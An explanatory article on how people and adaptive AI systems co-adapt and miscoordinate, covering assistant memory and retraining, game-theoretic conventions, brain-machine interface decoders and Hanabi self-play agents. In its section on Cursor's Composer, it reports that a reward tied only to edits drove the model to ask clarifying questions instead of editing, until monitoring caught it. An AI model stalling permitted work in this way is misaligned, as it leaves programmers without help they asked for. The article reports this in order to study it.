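# How people and AI systems that adapt to each other can fail to coordinate

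## What happens when a person and a machine adapt to each other

In mutual adaptation, two parties each change their behaviour in response to the other's. People do this with one another all the time, and engineers and psychologists also study it between a person and a machine, sometimes calling it "co-adaptation" or "co-learning". For example, a patient learns to move a cursor with brain signals while software re-estimates what those signals mean. A programmer learns how to phrase requests to a coding assistant while the company behind it retrains the assistant on programmers' reactions. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) dates the first study of this kind to 2002, when a person and a software agent played a game in which they guessed each other's state of mind.

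In most learning that involves machines, one side adapts while the other stays the same. Someone learning to type adapts to a keyboard that doesn't change, so what they learn from each mistake still applies later. Conversely, a dictation program adjusts to a speaker's accent on the assumption that the speaker will keep talking the same way.

The speaker may also adapt to the program. Suppose speech recognition software mishears a woman, and she begins to over-pronounce. The program then collects recordings of a voice she uses with nobody else and fits itself to that voice. If she later relaxes, it mishears her again. Neither she nor the program's designers wanted her to talk that way, but each adjustment was sensible given what the other side had just done. Each side learns from behaviour that is partly out of date and partly a response to its own earlier behaviour.

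### How AI systems adapt, and how fast

Current AI systems adapt fastest within a conversation. The underlying model stays the same, but each reply depends on what the user has typed so far, so a complaint about long answers can shorten the next one. Stored memory carries these adaptations into later conversations. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that the system updates continually from past chats, and says that memory may also draw on files and on connected apps such as Gmail. Users can correct or delete the summary, but deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. The summary also omits some details that the system may use, and the sources listed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it, so users may be unable to find out why the answers have changed.

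Retraining is slower and changes the model more deeply, because it alters the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. In one common form, training on human feedback, developers adjust a model towards outputs that people rate highly or respond to favourably. The feedback can be explicit, as when a rater picks the better of two answers, or inferred from behaviour, as when a programmer keeps a suggested edit.

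The software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses unusually quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor serves the current version to users, turns their responses into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights by reinforcement learning (training by reward), checks the result for regressions on test suites, and releases it. For Tab, its code-completion model, Cursor reported that releasing a version and gathering data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which it called fast by industry standards. In a comparison test on Composer 1.5, edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

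The same post gives a small example of unintended behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write, so training pushed it to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some of those questions were presumably welcome, but the incentive to ask never reversed, and left unchecked it drove editing rates down steeply. The team caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

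These are a company's figures about its own product, and they cover only how the machine adapts to programmers. The reward would rise if Composer wrote better code, but it could also rise if programmers started reading its edits less carefully before keeping them. A count of surviving edits is not enough to tell these causes apart.

The slowest change is replacement, in which a company swaps one version of a system for another. This typically happens after months, and the user encounters all the changes at once. Companies can also replace parts of the system other than the model. For example, OpenAI compares three generations of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

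These routes differ not only in speed but also in whose behavior the system adapts to. Memory fits a system to one person, while retraining usually fits it to the average behavior of thousands of users. One programmer's habits therefore have little effect on the next version, although she will adapt to that version individually. The effect of speed depends on how fast the other party changes. If one party changes far more slowly, the faster one is adapting to a nearly fixed target, much like a person learning to type. This is no longer true when both change at a similar pace, or when a partner that has been stable for months changes overnight.

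### Policies, equilibria and conventions

Most of the terms for describing this mutual adaptation come from game theory, the mathematics of interdependent decisions. A policy is a rule that says what a person or machine does in each situation, such as "brake when the light turns amber". A best response is the behaviour that serves a party best, given what the other is doing. An equilibrium is a pair of behaviours from which neither party gains by changing alone, though it is not necessarily a good outcome. If one party moves first and allows for the other's reply, the result is called a Stackelberg equilibrium.

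There are often several equilibria, and a convention can settle which one the two parties follow. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and each party follows it because the other does. For example, drivers can coordinate by all keeping left or all keeping right. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how two competent, well-meaning parties can still collide.

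Such a collision is a case of miscoordination, in which partners with a shared goal fail because their behaviours do not fit together. A mild version occurs when a phone call drops and both people ring back at once, so both find the line engaged. Hammond and colleagues use the word only for parties with identical preferences over outcomes, such as teammates who win or lose together. This excludes two people competing for the same prize.

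They also staged an example by training one language model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left, then putting both in the same simulated traffic. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment is small and was designed to make the models clash, but it shows that one conflicting rule can be enough to stop them from coordinating. Neither model adapted to the other during the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether a pair that could adapt would have recovered or swerved back and forth.

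Drift is a gradual change in behaviour, belief or preference that results from the interaction without either party choosing it. In a busy restaurant, people at each table talk a little louder to be heard over the next, until everyone is shouting. Lock-in is a pattern that persists, even when a better one exists, because either party would be worse off abandoning it alone or cannot do so. A group of friends may stay for years on a messaging app they all dislike because whoever leaves first will have nobody to write to.

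### Two corrections of one error

A little arithmetic shows how two good learners can make a bad pair. Suppose a cursor lands 10 millimetres to the right of where its user aims. The user notices and aims further left. The software also notices, and shifts the cursor to the left. Let the user's correction remove a fraction *a* of the error and the software's a fraction *b*, with both working from the same observed error *e*. What remains after the round is

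*e* − *ae* − *be* = (1 − *a* − *b*)*e*

so each round multiplies the error by 1 − *a* − *b*. The fractions are learning rates: they say how far each party changes its behaviour in response to one new observation.

If both overcorrect slightly, with *a* = *b* = 1.1, either one alone would still bring the cursor to the target. Each would multiply the error by 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, so 10 millimetres would become −1, then 0.1, then almost nothing. Together they multiply it by 1 − 2.2 = −1.2. The cursor goes from 10 millimetres right of the target to 12 left, then 14.4 right, then 17.3 left, and each responds to the growing error with a bigger correction.

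The error shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which means that *a* + *b* must lie between 0 and 2. If only one party adapts, it can use any rate in that range. So testing the software with a user who doesn't adapt cannot show that the pair will be stable, and neither can testing the user with fixed software. If *a* = *b* = 1, either party adapting alone would remove the whole error, but together they flip it from 10 to −10 and back forever, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction.

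Smaller corrections would fix this, and so would taking turns. If the software waits for the user's correction to take effect before making its own, the factor for a full round becomes (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is 0.01 at the rates above. A good partner model, meaning a belief about how the other party behaves and will react, also helps. Software with an accurate model of this user, whose rate is 1.1, would set *b* to −0.1 to cancel the small overshoot, and the error would vanish in one round. A wrong partner model can be worse than correcting too little. Software built for a user who never adjusts would set *b* to 1, and with this user the factor would be −1.1, so the error would grow each round.

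Real people do not correct by a constant fraction, since they slow down or give up when things go badly. Still, the problem matters in practice for brain-machine interfaces, which use software called a decoder to translate brain signals into movement. If the decoder adapts too quickly, it and its user can become unstable together.

Hammond and colleagues generalise the point in their discussion of destabilising dynamics. In classical game theory, researchers look for equilibria and assess whether they are desirable. Hammond and colleagues propose treating a group of adapting agents as a non-linear dynamical system, a set of equations for how quantities change over time. If the agents do not learn, the quantities are their actions and the state of the environment. If they do learn, their policies also change, and settings such as the learning rate help determine how. The policies may reach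 an equilibrium, but they are not guaranteed to.

Mutual adaptation can create a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its input. Hammond and colleagues cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Adaptation can also produce cycles. Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns the value of its actions from rewards, reaches an optimal policy under modest conditions when the program learns alone, but several Q-learners with partly different goals can keep adjusting to one another's policies without ever settling. Learning systems can also become chaotic, so that tiny differences at the start lead to entirely different behaviour later. A slight change in a setting can abruptly change how a whole system behaves (a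 phase transition). Finally, a system can meet conditions unlike those of its training because the parties around it have changed since then (distributional shift).

Several remedies they discuss have counterparts in the cursor example. Regulators could limit the size of learning updates, which amounts to keeping *a* + *b* small, or stop systems from updating simultaneously, which amounts to taking turns. They could also require a system to pause, or return to earlier behaviour, once it crosses some threshold. It is less clear how far the theory applies to people, because it mostly concerns AI systems interacting with one another. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have studied the dynamics mainly in small, abstract games with simple learners. They knew of no case of chaos in a frontier AI system.

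### Settled on the worse option

The cursor pair fails because it cannot settle. A pair can also settle too well. Suppose a person can put requests to a search assistant as bare keywords (A) or as full questions (B), and the assistant can interpret what it receives in either way. They share a goal, so each outcome has the same value for both:

| | Assistant expects A | Assistant expects B |
|---|---|---|
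| Person uses A | 1 | 0 |
| Person uses B | 0 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both to choose B. But if the assistant expects keywords, the person does best by using keywords, which scores 1 instead of 0, and if the person uses keywords, the assistant does best by expecting them. A pair that has settled on keywords (A) is therefore in equilibrium, and either party that switches to B alone scores 0.

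The longer a person and an assistant have both chosen A, the harder it is for them to switch to B, even though A has become no better. Let *p* be the probability that a party assigns to its partner choosing B. Choosing B then earns 2*p* on average and choosing A earns 1 − *p*, so B is better only when *p* exceeds one third. Suppose each party estimates *p* from how often the partner has chosen B in the past. After 20 rounds of A, the person would have to use full questions 11 times in a row before the assistant's best response changed. In each of those rounds the person gives up the 1 point that a keyword would have earned, and it takes another 11 rounds with both on B to make up the loss. After 200 rounds of A, the person would need 101 attempts.

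A party that discounted old evidence would switch sooner, but this amounts to a higher learning rate, which is what made the pair with the cursor fail, so no speed of adaptation is safe in both situations.

Talking could solve the problem. Hammond and colleagues note that parties with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces its intention and the others follow, since none has a reason to lie or deviate. A person can tell a colleague, "From now on, I'll ask full questions." Whether a machine can act on such an announcement depends on its design. If it learns only from a log of past requests, it will keep expecting keywords, because that is what the log contains.

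### What researchers have measured

There is little direct evidence about pairs in which both sides adapt. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and could code a direction of adaptation in only 27. The person adapted to the AI system in 12 of these, the system adapted to the person in 8, and both adapted in 7. The other 23 used single-shot designs in which neither side adapts. Only 11 of the 50 works covered more than one episode of interaction. Moghaddam and Alipour regard this as the deeper problem, because mutual adaptation happens over a series of interactions and cannot be observed in a single encounter. They chose the works to cover the range of mechanisms, so 7 in 50 is not an estimate for the whole field.

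In apparent contrast, the scoping review by Kumar and colleagues classed 69 of 82 papers as two-way. That share was bound to be high because they searched for terms such as "co-learning" and "mutual adaptation" in work published before January 2024, and required papers to involve two-way learning, with a few exceptions for comparison. Many of the papers also provide less evidence of two-way learning than the label suggests. Of the 77 in the review's main table (its totals vary), 23 reported no participants and 15 had fewer than ten. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories. Kumar and colleagues complain that authors use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that "co-" sometimes means "mutual" and sometimes only "collaborative".

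Researchers' aims also bias the evidence. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) describes earlier work on mutual adaptation and human-AI teams as aiming for smoother teamwork on a given task. Researchers with that aim will tend to report whether adaptation helped, and have less reason to follow a pair whose coordination slowly gets worse.

Some of the most favourable results come from studies without human participants. *Co-Alignment* (2025) argues that humans and AI systems should adapt to each other, rather than the AI alone conforming to the human. It reports a 46% improvement in how well the partners worked together and a 23% gain in robustness under unfamiliar conditions. However, it used surrogates in place of people and leaves tests with human subjects to future work. Surrogates adapt as their designers specified, so these tests can't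 show how people adapt, which is what most needs measuring.

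## Brain-machine interfaces: two learners and one mapping

People usually need a brain-machine interface because injury or disease has cut off the normal pathway from brain to muscle. Electrodes record neural activity, a decoder turns the recording into a command for a cursor or prosthetic limb, and the user watches the result and corrects it. Some related devices read muscle activity or small body movements instead. The user can learn to produce signals that the decoder reads well, and engineers can refit the decoder to the user's signals.

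A simple decoder computes the cursor's velocity, *y*, as a weighted sum, *y* = *Du*. The vector *u* lists the firing rates of the recorded neurons, and the matrix *D* holds the weights, which set how strongly each neuron pushes the cursor in each direction. The user supplies the encoder, the rule that turns an intention into neural activity. A neuron with a rightward weight is useful only if it fires when the user wants to go right, so the encoder and decoder can be judged only together.

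How quickly the brain adapts to a changed decoder depends on what neural activity the change requires. Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023), in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*, review experiments in which researchers altered a working decoder, for example by rotating the direction in which neurons moved the cursor. The brain could counteract such a rotation within tens to hundreds of trials, mostly by re-aiming, that is, producing a familiar pattern of activity for a different target. Alterations that required neurons to fire together in new combinations took days of training. Dadarlat and colleagues also warn that a decoder chosen for its accuracy on recorded data may help little in use, because the user reacts to its errors.

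### Refitting the decoder while someone uses it

In closed-loop decoder adaptation, software changes the decoder's weights while the user is controlling the device. The procedure starts with a rough decoder, which engineers often fit to recordings of natural arm movements. A paralysed patient cannot make those movements, so she imagines moving instead. Control is usually poor at first. She then tries to steer the cursor to targets on a screen while the software records her neural activity.

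Improving the weights requires knowing where she meant to move the cursor, which no sensor measures. During practice, the software has the target's position, so it can use the direction to the target as her intended direction throughout. If the cursor veered right of the target, the software counts that as the decoder's error. It then computes the weights that would have turned the recorded activity into the movements she presumably intended. *Advances in Neuroprosthetic Learning and Control* (Carmena, 2013) mentions two alternatives to task goals: Bayesian methods by which a decoder trains itself, and error signals taken directly from the brain.

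The software can adopt the newly fitted weights outright or move only part of the way towards them:

*D*<sub>new</sub> = (1 − *γ*)*D*<sub>old</sub> + *γD*<sub>fit</sub>

The fraction *γ* is the decoder's learning rate. The user then practises with the changed decoder, and the cycle repeats. SmoothBatch, an algorithm from Carmena's laboratory, updates the decoder every one to two minutes. Carmena reports that it improved performance quickly no matter how bad the starting decoder was. This would matter most for patients who cannot move.

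### How refitting can undo the user's learning

Suppose a decoder sends the cursor 20 degrees to the right of where the user aims, and she has learned to aim 20 degrees to the left so that it goes straight. Overnight, engineers replace it with an unbiased decoder, fitted to recordings of her imagining natural movements. She still aims 20 degrees left out of habit, so the cursor goes 20 degrees left. The new decoder is more accurate, but she controls the cursor less accurately until she unlearns her correction. Dadarlat and colleagues report this kind of aftereffect from experiments in which researchers removed a disturbance after the brain had adapted to it.

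Refitting during use avoids that shock, but the guess about her intention can go wrong. Suppose she has learned to aim only 12 degrees left, so the cursor still goes 8 degrees right of the target. The software pairs her "12 degrees left" signals with a straight path to the target and fits a decoder that shifts everything 12 degrees to the right. This works if she keeps aiming 12 degrees left, though she must then maintain a partial correction. If she meanwhile aims another 8 degrees left to correct the error she last saw, the cursor lands 8 degrees left of the target, because she and the software have both corrected the same error. Carmena calls the general difficulty a "moving-target" problem.

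In early animal experiments, researchers trained a new decoder at the start of every session. The animals could master an easy task within a day, but on harder tasks their performance varied from day to day and they did not consolidate the skill. Carmena's group then kept one decoder fixed across days while recording from a stable set of neurons in the primary motor cortex of monkeys. The monkeys retained the skill and could recall it readily. They also learned a second decoder with the same neurons, without interference with the first.

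This is good evidence that the brain can form a lasting motor memory for a decoder. It is weaker evidence about the decoder alone, because the experiment combined fixed weights with stable recordings, and Carmena attributes the result to the stability of the whole circuit. Implanted devices often lack that stability. Wilson, Stein and colleagues report in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that these devices need frequent recalibration because changes in neural activity accumulate. A decoder that never changes will therefore stop matching the neural activity of even a user who has learned it perfectly.

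In 2013, Carmena proposed that future studies try a compromise, in which the decoder adapts early on until control reaches a certain level and then stays fixed for a long time while the brain refines its part.

An experiment with people shows that continual refitting need not be harmful, at least over a short period. In *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020) had 20 unimpaired volunteers steer a cursor by moving their arms. A map converted eight sensor signals into the cursor's two coordinates. Ten volunteers kept the same map throughout. For the other ten, software continually turned the map towards the directions in which their arms moved most, so it needed no estimate of what they intended.

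Volunteers soon became faster at reaching targets during 18 minutes of practice. Those with the fixed map still put a good deal of effort into arm movements that had no effect on the cursor, more than those with the adaptive map did. The adaptation did not impair performance on a tracking task they had not practised. The session lasted about an hour, so the experiment couldn't show whether the skill survives overnight. The researchers also froze the map for the last minute of practice and for the tracking task, so the experiment couldn't show how people cope with a new task while the map is still changing.

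### Do the two learning rates have to match?

De Santis (2021), in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, simulated pairs like these with different learning rates. The simulated user produces random movements *q*, each a list of eight numbers, and the map *B* converts them into two cursor coordinates, *p* = *Bq*. Each movement earns a reward equal to the share of its power that reaches the cursor:

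*r* = ‖*Bq*‖² / ‖*q*‖²

A movement's score, *r*, is 0 if it has no visible effect and 1 if it passes through the map completely. The user shifts towards rewarded movements at a rate *ηr*, where *η* is her maximum learning rate. The map shifts towards whatever movements she makes, at a rate *γ*.

De Santis tried 400 combinations of the rates *η* and *γ*, with each rate between 0.0001 and 0.1, and ran each combination 20 times. A run lasted 40,000 steps, or roughly 10 to 15 minutes of practice. The main outcome was the angle between the two directions in which the user moved most and the two directions the map read, where 0 degrees was a perfect match. When the rates were equal, the final angle averaged 0.87 degrees. Across all combinations it averaged 11.5 degrees, while users with a fixed map ended at 40 degrees or more on average.

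The pairs did worst when a fast map (*γ* of at least 0.01) was paired with a very slow user (*η* below 0.001), or a slow map with a very fast user. De Santis found these regions by simulation, and they are not a proved condition for stability. These pairs ended up misaligned, which is a different failure from a cursor that swings ever more widely. Good alignment is partly built into the model, since the map adapts to whatever the user does. The model has no targets, so an aligned pair might still be unable to hit one.

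Earlier theoretical work that De Santis cites reached different conclusions. One study found that a stable equilibrium is more likely when the user and the interface learn at different rates. Others found that an interface that adapts too fast quickly makes the pair unstable and stops the user from adapting.

These results can all be true because stability and alignment are different. Matching the two learners' adaptation rates may help them find a good mapping, but it does not ensure that they settle. In the earlier cursor example, equal rates could together be too high for the pair to settle, even though either party would have settled if it had adapted alone.

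Engineers would also need to know the user's learning rate to match it. De Santis fitted the user model to recordings from ten people with fixed maps and got the best average fit at *η* = 0.0013, but the participants' learning curves differed greatly. One person's rate also changes if, as Dadarlat and colleagues describe, she can re-aim within minutes but needs days to form new patterns of activity. A decoder that adapts at the right speed in her first session may be far too fast when she has to form those new patterns.

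### Taking turns on one objective

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, come to a much calmer picture by treating the user and the decoder as two parts of one optimisation problem. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the intended cursor position at time *t*. The user's encoder *A* turns it into neural activity *y<sub>t</sub>*, and the decoder combines that activity with its own previous estimate:

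*y<sub>t</sub>* = *Ax<sub>t</sub>* + noise

*x̂<sub>t</sub>* = *Fy<sub>t</sub>* + *Gx̂<sub>t−1</sub>*

*F* and *G* are the decoder's weights. The shared objective, which both sides try to make as small as possible, is

*L*(*A*, *F*, *G*) = average of ‖*x̂<sub>t</sub>* − *x<sub>t</sub>*‖² + *λ* · penalty(*A*)

Without the penalty, the best encoder would make neurons fire infinitely hard to overcome the noise. The penalty prevents this and also discourages large changes in how neurons fire together, which users find hard to learn.

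Co-adaptation then amounts to coordinate descent, in which each side improves in turn while the other holds still. *L* falls or stays the same when the user moves from *A*<sub>0</sub> to a better *A*<sub>1</sub>, and again when the software improves *F* and *G* for *A*<sub>1</sub>, so the pair can't get steadily worse. It also can't do better than the lowest value of *L* over all possible pairs. Merel and colleagues therefore propose computing the best decoder in advance and giving it to the user, so that only she has to learn. In tests, people who controlled a cursor through simulated neural signals could learn to match such a decoder and gained the expected advantage.

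The guarantee depends on the user and the software taking turns to adapt. In a real session, the user corrects her aim from one trial to the next while the software refits to data from a minute or two ago, so each may be adapting to an outdated version of the other. Each step must also lower the objective, and an overcorrection does not. De Santis's simulated pair breaks the assumptions in another way, because the user follows a reward while the map imitates her movements, so no single quantity has to fall at each step.

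Merel and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could fail if engineers cannot describe the user's objective or the limits on her learning, or if the optimisation is too hard, but they note that the same problems would hamper an adaptive decoder. Coordinate descent can also, in principle, stop at an encoder and decoder that neither side can improve alone, even though a better pair exists. This did not happen in their tests, which used up to 200 neural channels and reached the same value of the objective from different random starts. However, those tests used a linear encoder and known noise. A decoder computed in advance also goes out of date when the neural signals drift.

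*Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) gives a condition under which co-adaptation outperforms learning with a fixed decoder with high probability. This need not contradict the limit that Merel and colleagues derive, because a fixed decoder may be a poor one and their limit concerns the best one. The condition is hard to check, because it requires knowing how the user's lowest expected error would have changed over time with the fixed decoder.

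### Who did the adapting?

When the performance of a user and decoder improves, it is hard to tell which was responsible. Merel and colleagues note that both may change and still do no better than if only one had. Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues, in *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, tried to measure how the user adapts. People controlled a cursor with muscle activity while the decoder adapted, and the researchers repeatedly used linear regression to fit an encoder to each person's signals. The decoder's learning rate affected both performance and the fitted encoders, which suggests that a designer can shape how people learn.

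Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that the method measures the user and the interface together and does not uniquely identify what the user is doing. To prove this, Waggoner compares a user who never changes with one whose behaviour varies within each measurement period in ways that cancel out. The regression returns the same encoder for both.

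This shows that the method can miss a change in the user. Waggoner also argues that it can report a change that did not happen, but the proof does not establish this, because a regression on a perfectly linear, unchanging user gives the right answer whatever the decoder does. A false report is possible if the user's responses are not linear. For example, a user's muscle activity might rise with distance from the target but level off when the target is far away. As the decoder improves and the cursor spends more time close to the target, the fitted line gets steeper, even though the user's habits are the same. Waggoner suggests adding random changes to the decoder, independent of the user's behaviour, to separate this effect from real changes in the user.

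### Does information about the user's intention keep growing?

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose a law of human-machine co-adaptation in *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces*. The law concerns mutual information, which measures in bits how much a signal reduces uncertainty about what the user intends. They write that under "effective learning conditions", the expected mutual information does not fall as the user and the decoder adapt, and its growth levels off as it nears the capacity of the recording channel.

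Fu and colleagues derive the law only by assuming it. Their theorem on closed-loop convergence assumes that expected information never decreases from one step to the next, which they call the effective learning condition. Their worked example, an interface with four flickering targets, assigns the user 1.25 bits out of a possible 2 and then uses the same assumption to predict improvement with training. It contains no new experiment. They acknowledge that information can fall or oscillate if feedback is poor, the user learns in the wrong direction or the signals drift.

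Even where the assumption holds, it is a poor measure of coordination. Suppose a user produces one clear pattern for "left" and another for "right", which gives 1 bit of information. If a refit swaps the two commands, the signals still carry 1 bit, but every movement goes the wrong way.

The user's signal can also carry less information while her control improves. A user who dislikes effort might choose a signal strength *e* to minimise (1 − *de*)² + *e*², where *d* is how much the decoder amplifies her signal. The first term is the squared distance by which the cursor misses a target one unit away, and the second is her effort. Her best choice is *e* = *d*/(1 + *d*²). As *d* rises from 1 to 3, her signal weakens from 0.5 to 0.3, while the cursor goes from covering half the distance to covering 90% of it. With the same background noise, the weaker signal carries less information, but she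 is no worse off as long as the noise is small enough to amplify safely.

### Pilots and adaptive flight controls

Aviation has a much older version of the problem. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections get out of sync with the aircraft's response. The nose rises, the pilot pushes the stick forward, and the aircraft reacts late. The pilot mistakes the delay for a weak response and pushes harder, so the nose drops too far and the next correction is even bigger. In 1993 a Saab Gripen fighter crashed this way at an air display in Stockholm, after the pilot's large, rapid stick movements exceeded what the control surfaces could follow. The pilot ejected and survived. Only the pilot was adapting, since the flight computer followed fixed rules.

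An adaptive flight controller changes its own settings in flight. One of the American X-15 rocket planes had one that adjusted its gain, meaning how strongly it moved the control surfaces in response to an error. On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams was flying this plane at about five times the speed of sound when it went into a spin. The plane came out of the spin, but the controller then began a sustained oscillation and did not reduce its gain as the air grew denser. The plane broke up and Adams died.

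The crash shows that an adaptive controller can become dangerous with a person on board, but it is not evidence of mutual adaptation. The oscillation was between the controller and the aircraft, and investigators attributed Adams's initial loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo.

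## Hanabi: conventions that machines learn without people

Unlike a brain-machine interface, which fits its decoder to the person who will use it, many game-playing agents train without people. In self-play, an agent trains by playing with copies of itself, sometimes for millions of games. The copies adapt to one another and settle on conventions. A person who plays with the agent after training has never seen these conventions and may have only one game to work them out.

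Researchers often study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game that lets partners communicate very little. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5. Players build one stack for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they add, up to 25. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names one colour or rank and identifies all the cards in a partner's hand that match it. Players share a stock of eight hints, which they replenish by discarding. A third failed play ends the game, and under strict scoring the team then gets zero.

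### One hint, two readings

Suppose Ann and Ben have built the red stack up to 2 and have not started any other. Ben draws the red 3, which he could play at once if he knew what it was. Ann can point it out by saying "3" or "red", since each word matches only that card in his hand.

If she says "3", Ben learns that the new card is a 3 of unknown colour. The deck has two 3s in each colour and he has seen none of them, so the card is red with probability 2/10. If he takes the hint literally and plays the card, he has an 80% chance of failing. If she says "red" instead, he still has a 75% chance of failing, because only two of the eight unseen red cards are 3s.

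A convention supplies the missing information. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained one agent, Rank Bot, that almost always signals a playable card by its rank, and another, Color Bot, that tends to signal it by colour. If Ben follows the rank convention, he plays the 3 and scores, but if he follows the colour convention, he may keep the card, reasoning that Ann would have said "red" if it were playable.

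### How self-play rewards private signals

At the start of training, agents act almost at random. One copy of an agent may happen to say "yellow" when its partner's newest card is playable, whether or not that card is yellow, and the partner may happen to play it. They score, and the training algorithm makes both actions more likely in similar situations. The signal then succeeds more often, which reinforces it further. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions Hanabi agents that learned to use "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

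Another training run could just as easily attach that meaning to blue. If a pair used the five colours to indicate which of five cards to play, and ignored the rule that a hint must match a card, there would be 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign colours to positions, all with the same score. Two runs that each chose one of these codes at random would match once in 120 times. On average, they would agree on only one colour in five.

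In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with the same leading self-play method, varying only the random seed and the network structure. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, an agent used a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

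Self-play had worked very well in competitive games such as chess and Go, where this weakness does little harm. Carroll and colleagues explain that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that prepares for the best possible opponent does at least as well against a weaker one. In a cooperative game, an agent that counts on its partner may choose a plan that fails badly if the partner does something else. In their example, the agent passes up a safer option because it expects 8 points from its plan, but it gets 1.

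### Other-Play: practising with a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the levers are indistinguishable, the strangers can only choose at random, and they match one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, both players can identify it and score 0.9, while choosing at random among the other nine scores 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. Agents trained by self-play never settle on the 0.9 lever, because an agent and its copy can agree on one worth 1.

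Other-Play changes what the agent practises for. Let *J*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *π*<sub>2</sub>) be the expected score when the two players follow policies *π*<sub>1</sub> and *π*<sub>2</sub>. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest *J*. Other-Play instead maximises

average over *φ* of *J*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *φ*(*π*<sub>2</sub>))

where *φ* is a relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as shuffling the names of the nine equal levers. A plan to pull "lever 3" now earns only 1/9, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. The odd lever stays where it is under every relabelling, so a plan to pull it still earns 0.9.

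The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so swapping red and blue throughout the deck would leave the game unchanged. During training, each copy therefore sees the colours shuffled in its own way. A hint of "yellow" from one copy may reach the other as "blue", so a code that depends on a particular colour stops earning points. Ranks can't be shuffled this way because players must build each stack in order from 1 to 5.

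With Other-Play, the average score of separately trained agents rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and their self-play score barely changed. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to predict whether each of their own cards was playable. This alone raised the average to 17.65, and combining it with Other-Play raised it to 22.07.

"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" proves that Other-Play is the best rule for two designers to adopt if the labels mean nothing to either agent. That condition rarely holds for people. Two strangers choosing from a row of ten levers might both pick the leftmost because it stands out. The theory deliberately excludes such cues, so the proof doesn't show that Other-Play is the best way to prepare an agent for a human partner.

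### Twenty people and two agents

To test this, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, and the researchers told them nothing about either agent. Half played with the Other-Play agent first. Some decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with the Other-Play agent and one with the self-play agent. Teams kept their points if a third failed play ended the game.

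People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent averaged 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. It therefore played well with unfamiliar partners trained the same way but poorly with people. A third failed play ended 85% of its games with people, compared with 45% of the Other-Play agent's.

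The Other-Play agent did better than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. This is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004). But relabelling may not account for the whole difference, because the researchers downloaded the self-play agent from earlier work and trained the Other-Play agent themselves with more computing power.

The improvement also brought learned agents only about level with hand-written ones. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best average a rule-based agent had reached with people was 15 points, and that pairs of people on the website Hanab Live averaged 17.

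### What relabelling leaves in place

Other-Play removes only conventions that treat interchangeable things differently. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that shuffling the colours cannot disrupt. Agents can also build conventions on ranks, and Rank Bot is itself an Other-Play agent. Other-Play agents averaged 4.05 points when Cui and colleagues paired them with Color Bot, and 8.55 when paired with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human moves from about 209,000 online games.

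That second figure is not comparable with the much higher 15.75 points that Hu and colleagues recorded with people. Cui and colleagues take away all of a team's points after a third failed play, and the people Clone Bot imitates may have played differently from the members of a board game club.

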